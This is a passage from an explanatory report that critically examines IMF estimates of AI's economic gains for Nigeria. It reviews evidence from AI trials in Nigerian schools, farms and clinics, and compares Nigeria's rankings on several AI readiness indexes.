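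The regional figure of 2.1 percent is more likely to be an average than a median. In the text, the economists call it the median, meaning the gain of the country in the middle of the ranking. But in a chart that splits the GDP gain into the same parts, they label the numbers as an average in which larger economies count for more. The parts also add up exactly, which is unusual for medians. If the 0.2 percent is an average too, Nigeria's current gain could be slightly below 0.2 percent, because South Africa's larger gain pulls the average up.

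AI policy reforms can least guarantee the 1.9 points that come from new equipment. The economists assume all of this investment arrives within the ten years. They also report that African AI companies are finding it harder to raise money, and that venture capital on the continent fell to about $2.2 billion in 2024. If firms made only half of the expected investment, the GDP gain would be about 3 percent.

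### How fast would AI have to spread?

To judge how many Africans might use AI, Schindler and colleagues chart how electricity, mobile phones and the internet spread through the region after each became easy to use. They add two possible paths for AI, labelled 16 percent and 30 percent. According to a footnote in the annex, the low path follows electricity and the high path follows the average of mobile phones and the internet. Adoption is about 9 percent today, so even the low path would mean a large increase.

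The high-adoption scenario, however, requires faster adoption than the 30 percent path. The economists tie the 0.8-point gain from faster adoption to a rate of about 40 percent. No region in the paper has reached that rate, and the highest today is North America's, at 30 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the same gain to catching up with the levels already seen in other emerging and advanced economies, which would take adoption to 30 percent at most.

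The difference matters because the formula multiplies everything else by the adoption rate. For example, better farming advice doesn't help a farmer who never receives it. The table scales the economists' results for 40 percent adoption down to lower rates, assuming for simplicity that adoption is the same in every sector.

| Share using AI | Comparison | Productivity gain with today's exposure | Gain with farming and other sectors added |
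|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | the region today | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 16% | spread of electricity | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 30% | average of mobile phones and the internet | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 40% | high-adoption scenario | 1.0% | 2.1% |

If AI spread like mobile phones and the internet, the full productivity gain would be about 1.6 percent and the GDP gain about 3 percent. If it spread like electricity, the productivity gain would be about 0.8 percent and the GDP gain about 1.6 percent. Both scenarios give much larger gains than the estimate for current conditions, but the figure reported in headlines requires 40 percent adoption.

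The economists write that if adoption in Europe and the Western Hemisphere nearly doubled to about 40 percent, productivity there would rise by an extra 0.2 percentage points. By their formula, however, nearly doubling adoption should nearly double the gain of about 1 percent, which would add several times that amount. Their estimate for these regions may already assume more adoption than there is today, but they don't explain the difference.

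Some evidence suggests that 40 percent in ten years may be plausible for Nigeria. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of formal firms with at least five workers in several countries, including 777 firms in Nigeria. On average across the six developing countries, about 20 percent of firms had recently used an AI chatbot in their business, compared with 34 percent in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21 percent were using AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone.

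However, these firms are a small and unusual part of the Nigerian economy, and a company counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with ChatGPT. The formula depends on how much of the exposed work people do with AI. When the survey asked about AI agents or automated processes, the share of firms in the six countries fell to 10 percent. Schindler and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey as a sign of rapid adoption, but its figure of about two-thirds also counts any organisation that used generative AI in at least one part of its business.

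Access may not be enough either. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper (Imam and Temple, 2026), distinguishes between economies above and below a threshold of human capital, meaning the education and skills of their people. For economies with weaker capabilities, it recommends making AI cheaper to learn and put to use, rather than focusing only on access. In the IMF formula, a new user in Lagos saves as much on a task as an experienced one. If new users lack the training to check what the AI produces, the gain could fall short even with 40 percent adoption.

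### Effects on the rest of the economy

The formula leaves out changes in prices, wages and the share of workers in each industry. Schindler and colleagues discuss how these changes could raise or lower the gain.

The gain could be larger if AI improves something that many firms buy. For example, cheaper delivery lowers costs for the shops that use it, and their customers then have more money to spend on other things. The gain could be smaller if workers are slow to move to the firms that need them, or if customers don't want much more of what has become cheaper. A bookkeeper who works twice as fast with AI, for instance, may not find twice as many clients.

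The paper quantifies only one of these effects, the Baumol effect, which Kiendrebeogo puts at about 0.1 percentage points a year. Whether the economists are right to call that limited depends on which scenario the figure is for.

The Baumol effect of 0.1 can't apply to current conditions. Under those conditions, the whole gain from AI is only about 0.02 of a point a year for productivity and 0.04 for GDP, so an effect of 0.1 would outweigh it, and the annex states that the Baumol effect does not outweigh the benefits of AI. The annex describes two scenarios in Kiendrebeogo's study, both of which assume more adoption than today's. AI spreads like electricity in one and like the average of mobile phones and the internet in the other. The economists don't say which scenario produces the 0.1.

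The high-adoption scenario is closer, with a productivity gain of about 0.2 of a percentage point a year. Losing 0.1 of a point would halve that gain, leaving about 1.1 percent after ten years, and a loss of half is hard to call limited. This subtraction is only illustrative because the two models differ. Still, the economists' description of the effect as limited makes sense only if the gains in Kiendrebeogo's study were well above 0.2 of a point a year.

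The economists also acknowledge that Hulten's theorem, which the formula relies on, becomes inaccurate when changes are large. The formula is therefore least reliable for the high-adoption scenario, where the changes are largest, and could overstate or understate the gain.

### Who would gain in Nigeria?

A 2 percent gain for the whole economy could mean 2 percent more for everybody, or 20 percent more for a group that earns a tenth of all income and nothing for anyone else. If governments do nothing, Schindler and colleagues expect skilled workers to benefit first, mainly those in formal firms in finance, information technology and professional services. Clerical workers, small businesses and rural communities are among those likely to fall behind.

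Few Nigerians work in firms like these. About 84 million people in Nigeria had work at the end of 2023, according to BusinessDay. The National Bureau of Statistics found in mid-2024 that only 14.4 percent of workers were employees, which would be about 12 million people. The other 85.6 percent worked for themselves or in a family business. Informal work made up 93 percent of employment. The Guardian Nigeria's *What is the unemployment rate in Nigeria?* describes it as work without contracts, pensions or protection.

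Education largely determines who has a formal job. Almost everyone without schooling works informally, compared with only about a quarter of people who studied beyond secondary school. Location matters too, since one in five urban workers is an employee, compared with about one in eighteen rural workers.

The available evidence on AI use fits this pattern. Fan and Nguyen based their finding that professionals dominate AI use in developing economies on an index of how concentrated the value of that use is across occupations, calculated from Anthropic data for January 2025 to February 2026. The index is near 1 in developing economies, while in high-income ones it averages 0.4 to 0.5 and is falling in many of them. The data cover only one company's AI, so they could miss traders who use a competitor's free AI on their phones, but they would have to miss a great many to overturn the result.

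Larger firms are also more likely than smaller ones to have used a chatbot. In the six developing countries that the World Bank surveyed, 27 percent of firms with at least 20 workers had used one, compared with 17 percent of firms with 5 to 19. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than five workers, yet the Bank estimates that businesses with fewer than ten people employ almost 90 percent of workers in poorer countries.

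AI could do the most good in these small businesses, but its benefits there are also the least certain. The Nigerian Economic Summit Group, a private-sector think tank, found that 81 percent of Nigerian workers are in low-productivity sectors such as subsistence farming and retail, according to BusinessDay. A shopkeeper who can't afford an accountant might get useful advice on stock and prices from a chatbot. The World Bank describes an AI business mentor in Kenya that improved results for small firms overall but not for the less profitable ones, whose owners struggled to use it. If that happened in Nigeria, AI would widen the gap between more and less profitable small businesses, as well as the gap between small businesses and banks.

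Who benefits depends on where the growth comes from. The 0.2 percent gain under current conditions would go mostly to people who already work in offices. The farming gains in the high-adoption scenario would reach many more poor households, because 44.8 percent of rural workers are in agriculture. The direct benefits of those farming gains would favour men, since 36.7 percent of employed Nigerian men work in agriculture, compared with 20 percent of employed women.

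Farmers also wouldn't keep all of the gain. If AI helped most farmers in a district grow more maize, the price would probably fall, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Families who buy their food would be better off, but farmers without the AI advice would sell the same harvest for less. This may be a good outcome for a poor country overall, but a farmer promised higher yields would not expect it.

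Some of the gain would leave Nigeria, because GDP includes the profits of foreign owners. Nearly half of the 4 percent comes from new equipment, so if foreign companies own the data centres, part of the return would go abroad. Schindler and colleagues mention the risks that dominant platforms could extract large profits and that African countries could come to depend on foreign providers, but they don't estimate how much income those countries would lose.

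### Office work and first jobs

Clerical workers are the most at risk from AI, but estimates of how many jobs are at risk differ. The IMF paper estimates that 12.9 percent of African employment is in jobs that AI is more likely to replace and 9.8 percent is in jobs it is more likely to help. By contrast, the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that in low- and middle-income countries, generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation and could make 16.2 percent meaningfully more productive. In high-income countries, the shares are 14.2 and 18.7 percent.

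For a workforce of 84 million, the IMF's African average of 12.9 percent would mean about 11 million jobs that AI is more likely to replace, while the World Bank's average would mean fewer than 4 million at risk. Neither figure is an estimate for Nigeria. The gap comes partly from definitions. The IMF economists sort every highly exposed job into one of two groups, including jobs that AI may never take over, so their 12.9 percent is not a forecast of redundancies.

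Whether exposed jobs disappear depends on the balance of three effects. AI takes over some tasks, which reduces the need for workers. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more and the firm may need more staff. Finally, it creates new tasks, such as checking what the AI has written. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced workers much more in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, since sectors such as information technology might have grown even faster without AI.

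In October 2026, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, sounded more worried about AI at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok. According to allAfrica's *AI Could Widen Inequality, Disrupt Youth Employment, IMF Warns* (2026), she said that AI could improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and called its effect on work a "slow-moving tsunami". She was most concerned about young people, many of whom start in routine jobs and learn enough there to move up. If AI does the routine work, they may never get the experience that better jobs require.

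Georgieva was describing effects she said were already visible in advanced economies. In Nigeria, 14.4 percent of workers are in paid employment, so a young person's first job is more likely to be on a farm, at a stall or in a relative's workshop than at a desk. Her warning applies mainly to educated young people in cities, who compete for a small number of junior posts in administration, customer service and data processing.

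For them it may be more serious than for graduates in a rich country, because they have less to fall back on. The National Bureau of Statistics put unemployment among 15-to-24-year-olds at only 6.5 percent in mid-2024, but 15.1 percent of those with work had less than 40 hours a week and wanted more, and 12.5 percent of the age group were not in work, education or training. A graduate who can't get an office job will probably find other work, but it may pay little and teach few of the skills employers want.

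Young women have even fewer formal jobs open to them. The bureau found that 11.7 percent of employed women were employees, compared with 17.2 percent of men. Ojiezel's *Only 10.5% Women In Nigeria Have Formal Jobs* cites World Bank data for 2025 that put the share for women even lower. Women therefore have fewer office jobs to lose to AI, but also fewer of the jobs in which AI is most likely to raise pay.

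Georgieva urged governments to watch for changes in employment and act on what they learn. Nigeria is poorly placed to do so because its labour figures are out of date. The bureau released its figures for the second quarter of 2024 in November of that year, and BusinessDay has since criticised the delays in publishing newer ones. The Guardian Nigeria's guide to the subject still uses numbers from 2023 and mid-2024. Those numbers predate most of the AI use described here, so they can't show whether young Nigerians are already finding it harder to get a first job.

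## What have trials of AI in Nigerian schools, farms and clinics found?

Trials in schools, farms and clinics are part of the reason for hoping that AI could do much more for Nigeria than it does today. In the most detailed Nigerian trial, pupils who practised English with a chatbot for six weeks did better than pupils who did not. There is less evidence from farming than Schindler and colleagues suggest, and much of it concerns tools that nobody describes as AI. In two clinics in Kano, AI often changed what health workers prescribed, but doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement.

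### Six weeks with a chatbot in Benin City

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, in southern Nigeria. The organisers picked schools with computer rooms and invited all pupils in the first year of senior secondary school, who are usually about 15. Just over half were interested. A computer randomly assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a comparison group that had only their ordinary lessons. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike on average before the programme began.

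The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions in June and July 2024. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model at the time. Each session after the first covered a topic from the English syllabus. The teacher supplied an opening prompt, then walked around keeping pupils on task while they continued the conversation themselves. Power cuts and internet failures were common, but the pupils could use the chatbot for most of the sessions.

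The researchers wrote the prompts so that the chatbot would act as a tutor, helping pupils work out answers instead of supplying them. This may matter a great deal, because De Simone and colleagues cite a Turkish study in which pupils who depended on AI could end up learning less.

At the end, both groups took a multiple-choice test on paper, mostly on English, with some questions on AI and basic computing. Pupils who won a place, including those who skipped sessions, scored on average 0.24 of a standard deviation higher in English than the other group. That would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to ahead of about 59 of them. The effect is large by the standards of education research, since the median for reading in trials from poorer countries is 0.14.

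About half of the pupils without a place and more than a third of those with one never sat the final test. The comparison would be unfair if weaker pupils were more likely to miss it in one group than in the other, so De Simone and colleagues recalculated the results, giving more weight to pupils who resembled the missing ones.

| Test | Main estimate (standard deviations) | Adjusted for missing pupils |
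|---|---|---|
| Whole final test | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| English questions | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| AI questions | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Digital skills questions | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Regular school English exam | 0.21 | 0.13 |

They describe the effects as largely unchanged. That is fair for the final test as a whole, but the effect on the regular exam falls by about a third. The regular exam is the more demanding check because the schools set it themselves and it covered much more than the topics from the six weeks.

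The result also depends heavily on one school. Without Idia College, the largest of the nine, the effect on the whole test drops from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. De Simone and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and does not by itself lower it. By a rough calculation, pupils at Idia gained more than 0.6 standard deviations. An effect of 0.16 in the other eight schools would still be respectable, but the programme didn't work equally well everywhere.

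Girls, who made up more than three-quarters of the pupils, gained almost 0.4 of a standard deviation, while the estimated gain for boys was close to zero. De Simone and colleagues advise caution because a girls' school in the trial, which had unusually low marks beforehand, may account for part of the difference.

Pupils who were already doing well gained more too. A pupil one standard deviation above average in an earlier exam gained about 0.46, and one equally far below average gained about 0.16. Pupils from better-off homes also benefited more than poorer ones, many of whom had hardly used a computer before. The programme seems to have helped both weak and strong pupils, but it would probably widen the gap between them.

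On average, pupils attended 72 percent of the sessions, and each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.03 of a standard deviation. De Simone and colleagues project from this that a full school year of sessions could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. The top of that range would put an average pupil ahead of about 98 in 100 pupils. The projection assumes that pupils would keep learning as much from each session throughout the year, which a six-week trial can't establish.

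A World Bank team has since re-run the calculations, according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). This rules out calculation errors, but not problems such as the missing pupils.

### How six weeks became two years

Schindler and colleagues describe the gain as "roughly two years of schooling". The figure comes from De Simone and colleagues, who compare the gain with what Nigerian pupils normally learn in a year:

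years of schooling = effect of the programme ÷ normal gain in a year

Equating a gain of 0.31 of a standard deviation with two years of schooling implies that pupils normally gain only about 0.155 a year. The conversion makes the programme look good partly because pupils learn so little in a normal year. In a country where pupils learned twice as much, the same gain would count as one year.

The estimate also depends on the test used. The two-year figure comes from the whole test, including questions about AI, on which pupils who had just spent six weeks with a chatbot had an obvious advantage. The English questions alone give about 1.5 years. Dividing the effect on the regular school exam by the same 0.155 gives 1.3 years, or a little under 0.9 after adjusting for missing pupils.

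Even 0.9 of a year would be remarkable for at most 18 hours of sessions, but it would not mean that the pupils had covered most of a year's syllabus. They did better on a set of questions that they answered within a day or so of the last session, and nobody tested them again months later to see how much they remembered. De Simone and colleagues recommend using such figures to rank programmes, not as exact quantities.

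It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the chatbot. The other pupils got no extra lessons, so the trial compares AI tutoring with no tutoring. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with a teacher explains the result, since tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. They attribute the effect to the combination of chatbot, prompts and teacher, and suggest that a future trial include a group with human tutors and no AI.

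The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and a full year would cost an estimated $124. These figures include training, internet data and payments to tutors, but not electricity or school buildings. The chatbot was free. The programme still relied heavily on staff, with one tutor or monitor for every 12 pupils, counting back-ups.

### Advice for farmers

Schindler and colleagues write that digital advice raised yields by up to 15 percent in randomised trials in Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda. They cite *Digital solutions in agriculture drive meaningful livelihood improvements for African smallholder farmers*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. But the commentary does not contain that figure or report any randomised trial.

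The commentary credits two advice tools, RiceAdvice and NextGen Agroadvisory, with 25 percent higher yields of wheat and rice in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Mali. Its footnote cites RiceAdvice's web page and an article about Ethiopian wheat farmers whose yields rose by 25 percent, so the number seems to describe wheat in Ethiopia. The 15 percent may come from real trials, but a reader can't trace it through the economists' reference.

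Good evidence on RiceAdvice in Nigeria points to a smaller gain. Arouna, Michler and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial, reported in *One Size Fits All?*, that gave rice-growing households personalised fertiliser advice through a mobile app. Households that received only the advice harvested 7 percent more and made 10 percent more profit. They used no more fertiliser overall, so the advice seems to have helped them get more out of what they already had, which is close to what economists mean by a productivity gain. However, Arouna and colleagues describe the tool as a mobile application, not as AI.

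*Adoption impact and heterogeneity of mobile agricultural advisory technologies among smallholder farmers*, a study of 795 farmers in Ebonyi State, estimates a far larger gain of 1,907 kilograms of rice per hectare from the same app. It compares farmers who used RiceAdvice with similar farmers who did not, without random assignment. For that gain to be a 7 percent increase, the farms would have needed to produce about 27 tonnes per hectare beforehand, far beyond normal rice yields anywhere.

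The most likely reason for the gap is that farmers chose whether to use the app. Researchers can match users with non-users of similar age, experience and household size, but they can't easily match them on ambition or farming skill. Users were also more likely to own smartphones and have access to farm advisers. These advantages probably explain some of the extra rice.

The same doubt applies to the most striking AI result in the IMF paper. Schindler and colleagues report that an AI text-message service raised crop yields by 16.6 percent and farm income by 23 percent over one season, and that farmers who used it more gained more. The study, by Touza and others (2025), compared users with a matched control group and was not randomised. Keen farmers may both read more messages and grow more food. Schindler and colleagues do not name the country, and the study's title mentions only "Rural Africa",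 so this evidence does not show that the result came from Nigeria.

Another randomised trial involved maize farmers in northern Nigeria. According to VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022), a digital tool that combined site-specific fertiliser advice with information on expected returns could raise yields by encouraging farmers to use more fertiliser. That may be good for the farmers, but part of the bigger harvest then comes from the extra fertiliser.

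Phone advice for farmers has a longer record outside Nigeria, and the average gain is modest. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019), in *Realizing the potential of digital development*, pooled earlier studies and found that digital advice raised yields by 4 percent. It also raised the odds that farmers would adopt a recommended input by 22 percent. If 20 farmers in 100 would adopt the input without the advice, about 23 would adopt it with the advice.

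One trial's result may not be repeated in the next. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2019) reports that text messages to sugar cane farmers in Kenya raised yields by 11.5 percent, but that a follow-up trial of the same service found no significant effect.

| Study | Tool | Where | Randomised | Effect on yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arouna and colleagues | phone app | Nigeria | yes | +7% |
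| Ebonyi State study | the same phone app | Nigeria | no | +1,907 kg per hectare |
| Maize trial summarised by VoxDev | digital fertiliser advice | Nigeria | yes | increase |
| Touza and others | AI text messages | country not named in the IMF paper | no | +16.6% |
| Innovations for Poverty Action | text messages | Kenya | yes | +11.5%, then no significant effect |

The Touza study is the only one in the table whose authors call the tool AI. Farmers in Nigeria have access to newer chatbots, but the evidence on them is still mostly anecdotal. In Benue State, which has one farm adviser for every 23,000 farmers, the director of the advisory service has taught 170 people to use a chatbot called Farmer.chat and says it reduces the workload, Fast Company Middle East reports. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes an earlier project that developed prototypes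 of such tools in Kenya and India. The project's first user study covered more than 800 farmers, but a survey of users can only show whether farmers like the advice, not whether they harvest more.

These numbers matter for the high-adoption scenario because much of its gain comes from farming. In the earlier invented example, farms that used AI had to become 8 percent more productive to add 0.8 of a point to the economy's productivity. The gain in the Nigerian rice trial was close to that 8 percent. With the 4 percent average from Fabregas and colleagues, the same calculation gives only 0.4 of a point. AI could do better than older phone services, since a farmer can ask a chatbot a question and get an answer in a local language, but this still needs to be tested in trials.

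Advice that brings small gains can still be worth funding if it costs almost nothing to send. Fabregas et al. (2025), in *Digital information provision and behavior change*, studied six text-message programmes in Kenya and Rwanda. Innovation Commission's *Late Stage Innovation* cites their estimate that the benefits at scale would be 46 times the costs. A government could therefore have good reason to send farmers advice even if doing so barely raised GDP.

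### Second opinions in two Kano clinics

Few Nigerian patients in primary care see a doctor, and many instead see a community health extension worker with about three years of training. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large language model could give these workers the kind of feedback that a senior doctor gives a junior one. The study ran from 30 January to 17 October 2025, according to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* It took place at two clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, according to a copy of the trial record on Syfrah, and excluded emergencies, injuries, births and routine check-ups.

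The health worker wrote a care plan, read the AI's comments on it, and could then revise it. The researchers compared the two versions for the same patient, so they didn't need a separate group of patients without AI. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that they used the model "out of the box", without adapting it to Nigerian records. Many health workers in poor countries have no medical records to train a model on, and patients and staff who consult a chatbot privately would also use one that hasn't been adapted.

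Abaluck and colleagues judged the workers' plans in several ways, which makes the study unusually informative. Doctors at the clinics drew up their own plans for comparison and rated the workers' plans without knowing which version had AI help. The researchers also gave patients laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections. Academic doctors elsewhere later reviewed some of the written notes.

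Abaluck and colleagues report mixed results. Health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The academic reviewers preferred the plans made with AI help, but the doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. With AI, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, which saves money, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

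One plausible explanation is that AI improved the written plans more than the care. A reviewer who sees only the notes may be impressed by a thorough list of possibilities, while a doctor who has met the patient can tell that most of them don't apply. The study can't prove this, and the clinic doctors could also be wrong. Still, its results are a reason for caution about research that relies on reviewers alone.

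Another Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, relies on reviewers' opinions. It reports that reviewers preferred health workers' answers to patients' questions when the workers had help from ChatGPT, and that reviewers without medical training found these answers more trustworthy. Kind, clear answers are valuable in themselves, but the Kano study shows that favourable reviews can come with little improvement in diagnosis.

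Schindler and colleagues cite a more encouraging study from Kenya, by Korom and others (2025), which covered nearly 40,000 patient visits. With AI support, diagnostic errors fell by 16 percent and treatment errors by 13 percent. If health workers had misdiagnosed 20 patients in 100, a 16 percent drop would leave about 17. The Kenyan result strengthens the case for AI in African clinics, but it doesn't disprove the Nigerian one, since the tools, staff and quality measures may all have differed.

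### From a pilot to a national economy

The Benin City trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help Nigerian teenagers learn English despite power cuts and bad connections. But its pupils had volunteered, and their schools had computer rooms, trained teachers and monitors who checked that sessions ran as planned. A national programme would soon reach schools with none of these. De Simone and colleagues acknowledge that effects in education usually shrink as programmes grow, but expect better AI and smoother organisation to help.

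They also estimate that better English would raise a pupil's later wages by 14 percent, and that the benefits over a working life would be 161 to 260 times the cost of the pilot. They had no Nigerian data on how much employers pay for such skills, so they used Kenyan data, and they assumed that the benefit would last through 40 years of work.

That calculation may hold for a few hundred pupils but not for millions. An applicant with better English than the others may get a better job, but if all the applicants improve, the number of better jobs is still limited. The country would gain to the extent that better English made people more productive, but the average gain could be far less than 14 percent.

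The economic gains from better schooling would also come late. De Simone and colleagues assume that pupils start work at 20, so those who took part in 2024 would start in about 2029. Children who begin such a programme in the early 2030s would barely have started work by the end of the IMF economists' ten-year period. Better schooling could therefore be among the most valuable benefits of AI for Nigeria and still add very little to growth over that decade. Improvements in public health care are also easy to miss in GDP, because statisticians often value public services by what they cost, not by how many patients recover.

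*Digital Innovations and Agricultural Transformation in Africa*, by Tabe-Ojong, Abate and colleagues, finds that many digital services for farmers in Kenya and elsewhere in Africa remain pilots, with limited success at scale, despite encouraging evaluations. A pilot can depend on staff who visit farmers, fix phones and follow up with people who stop using the service, and perhaps no one will pay for that work across a whole country.

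A trial during a large rollout is better evidence. In eastern India, researchers randomised the order in which 13,675 rice farmers gained access to a digital advice service that reaches millions. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* reports that yields rose modestly and farmers were much less likely to lose a crop, with the benefits concentrated in areas that had certain kinds of bad weather. The Nigeria AI Scaling Hub, which funds the spread of pilots, could test its projects the same way by drawing lots to decide which schools, clinics or districts go first.

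## How does Nigeria compare with other African countries on AI?

Nigeria ranks first in Africa on an index of responsible AI and fourth in sub-Saharan Africa on an index of government readiness, but it scores well below South Africa, Kenya and Rwanda on the IMF's measure of preparedness. These indexes measure different things. Nigeria scores best on what its government has written about AI, and worse on its networks or the government's own use of technology.

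### Preparedness

The IMF calculates its AI Preparedness Index by averaging a country's scores in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. Schindler and colleagues advise readers to treat it "as a diagnostic, not as a ranking", because its main use is to help governments find their weak points. A high score means a country has the networks, skills and laws that would help people use AI, whether or not many people there are using it.

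Nigeria scored 0.34 on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *IMF scores Nigeria low in AI preparedness index*. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya ranks second in Africa on AI preparedness* gives scores of 0.5 for South Africa, 0.45 for Kenya and 0.44 for Rwanda. Vota (2026) reports averages of 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*. Nigeria's score is therefore close to the low-income average, even though the country is in the IMF paper's top five for estimated gains.

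These press figures may be unreliable. The Guardian Nigeria gives South Africa 0.35, far below the other report's figure, and gives France 7 on a scale that ends at 1. It also gives Tunisia 0.47, which would put Tunisia, not Kenya, second to South Africa. Nigeria's 0.34 could also be wrong, but a low score would fit with the IMF economists leaving Nigeria off their list of better-positioned countries.

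The index's age is a bigger problem. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* dates it to 2023, the year Tijani took office as minister. The score roughly describes what he inherited, so it can't show whether the ministry's policies have worked.

Poverty alone doesn't explain Nigeria's low score. The World Bank found 24 countries to be better prepared for AI than their economies would suggest, and Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. It has privacy laws in line with international standards and an office for responsible AI. Nigeria is in a higher income group but scores 0.1 lower than Rwanda.

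### Government readiness

The British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which rates how well a government can use AI to benefit the public. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars, and ranked Nigeria 70th.

Many reports rank Nigeria 72nd, its place in the December 2025 version of the Oxford Insights ranking. Oxford Insights replaced that version in January because some of its scores and rankings were wrong. Channels TV's *Nigeria's AI Journey Gains Momentum, Hits Global Top 35 For Policy* (2026) used the old numbers, which put Kenya 65th and South Africa 67th. The corrected version puts South Africa 65th and Kenya 68th. Nigeria is fourth in sub-Saharan Africa in both versions, but lower in Africa as a whole because Egypt is 52nd. Channels TV's list of the top ten African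 countries omits Egypt.

*Nigeria Ranks First in Africa on Latest Global AI Ranking Index*, a July 2026 statement from the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy, says that Nigeria climbed 31 places from 103rd. With the corrected rank the climb is 33 places, but Oxford Insights changed the index between the two rankings. The 2024 edition covered 188 countries and used 40 indicators in three groups, according to The Tashkent Times. It also had the narrower aim of rating how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Some of Nigeria's rise probably reflects real policy work and some may come from the new method, but the two ranks alone can't show how much is due to each.

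The table gives the scores from Iida and colleagues, out of 100 and rounded to whole numbers.

| Country | World rank | Policy capacity | Governance | AI infrastructure | Public sector adoption | Development and diffusion | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 52 | 100 | 68 | 48 | 60 | 48 | 61 |
| South Africa | 65 | 43 | 77 | 60 | 65 | 37 | 41 |
| Mauritius | 67 | 66 | 73 | 49 | 66 | 39 | 37 |
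| Kenya | 68 | 69 | 71 | 39 | 62 | 35 | 71 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 81 | 78 | 39 | 47 | 39 | 43 |
| Rwanda | 74 | 73 | 79 | 34 | 54 | 29 | 56 |
| Morocco | 86 | 23 | 79 | 48 | 35 | 31 | 40 |

Policy capacity covers whether a government has a clear plan for AI, commits resources to it and works with other countries. Nigeria ranks 35th in the world on this pillar and first in sub-Saharan Africa. Iida and colleagues attribute this to more investment in the domestic AI sector, detailed policy documents and a "stated intention" to cooperate more with other countries. The documents and the stated intention may have no noticeable effect on citizens.

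South Africa's policy score is probably low because it has been slower than several other African countries to adopt a national AI strategy. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists its strategy as still under development in April 2026, while Mauritius adopted one in 2018, Egypt in 2020, Rwanda in 2022, and Kenya and Nigeria in 2025. South Africa still ranks five places above Nigeria overall. It has much better infrastructure, and its government makes more use of digital technology.

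Nigeria's score for development and diffusion is more relevant to its standing as an AI economy. This pillar covers the maturity of a country's AI sector and whether it has enough skilled people to spread the technology. Nigeria scores 39.5, which ranks 56th in the world and is again the highest score in sub-Saharan Africa. However, Ethiopia and Mauritius are within a point of it, and Egypt is eight points ahead.

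The order of countries in the middle of the table depends partly on how much weight each pillar gets. With equal weights, Kenya would score about 58, Mauritius and Nigeria just under 55, and Rwanda and South Africa about 54, which would put Nigeria ahead of South Africa. The published ranking differs, so Oxford Insights must give some pillars extra weight, probably including infrastructure, since South Africa's lead is widest there. There is no objectively correct set of weights, and a gap of five places between Nigeria and South Africa is weak evidence of which government is readier.

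A high ranking also doesn't show that a government has funded its AI plans. Iida and colleagues report that many countries still lack dedicated funding for AI, even as more of them publish strategies.

### Responsible AI

Nigeria's best result is in the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published in July 2026. According to the center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, its researchers compared 135 countries by hiring one local expert in each to collect evidence on government policies, the work of civil society groups and the wider conditions for protecting people's rights. The evidence covers November 2023 to September 2025.

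Nigeria scored 45.93 out of 100, ahead of Egypt with 41.26 and Kenya with 39.53. Morocco, sixth in Africa, was the lowest-scoring African country above the world average of about 35. The 360 Mozambique article *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* confirms that Nigeria ranked 38th in the world. It lists scores of 29.68 for South Africa, which ranked 77th, and 26.29 for Mauritius, but wrongly places South Africa second in Africa.

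The researchers scored countries on how their governments protect people as AI spreads, not on their AI industries, so a country with a small AI industry can score higher than a country with a huge one. Singapore scored 45.21 and China 43.58, both slightly less than Nigeria, even though China has some of the world's most capable AI models and Nigeria has nothing close to them. The Kyrgyz Republic also came ahead of South Korea.

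Nigeria's total is the plain average of its scores on five themes, as reported by 360 Mozambique:

- 63.45 for trust and safety;
- 52.06 for inclusion and diversity;
- 49.63 for ethics and sustainability;
- 40.85 for labour and skills;
- 23.65 for the use of AI in public services.

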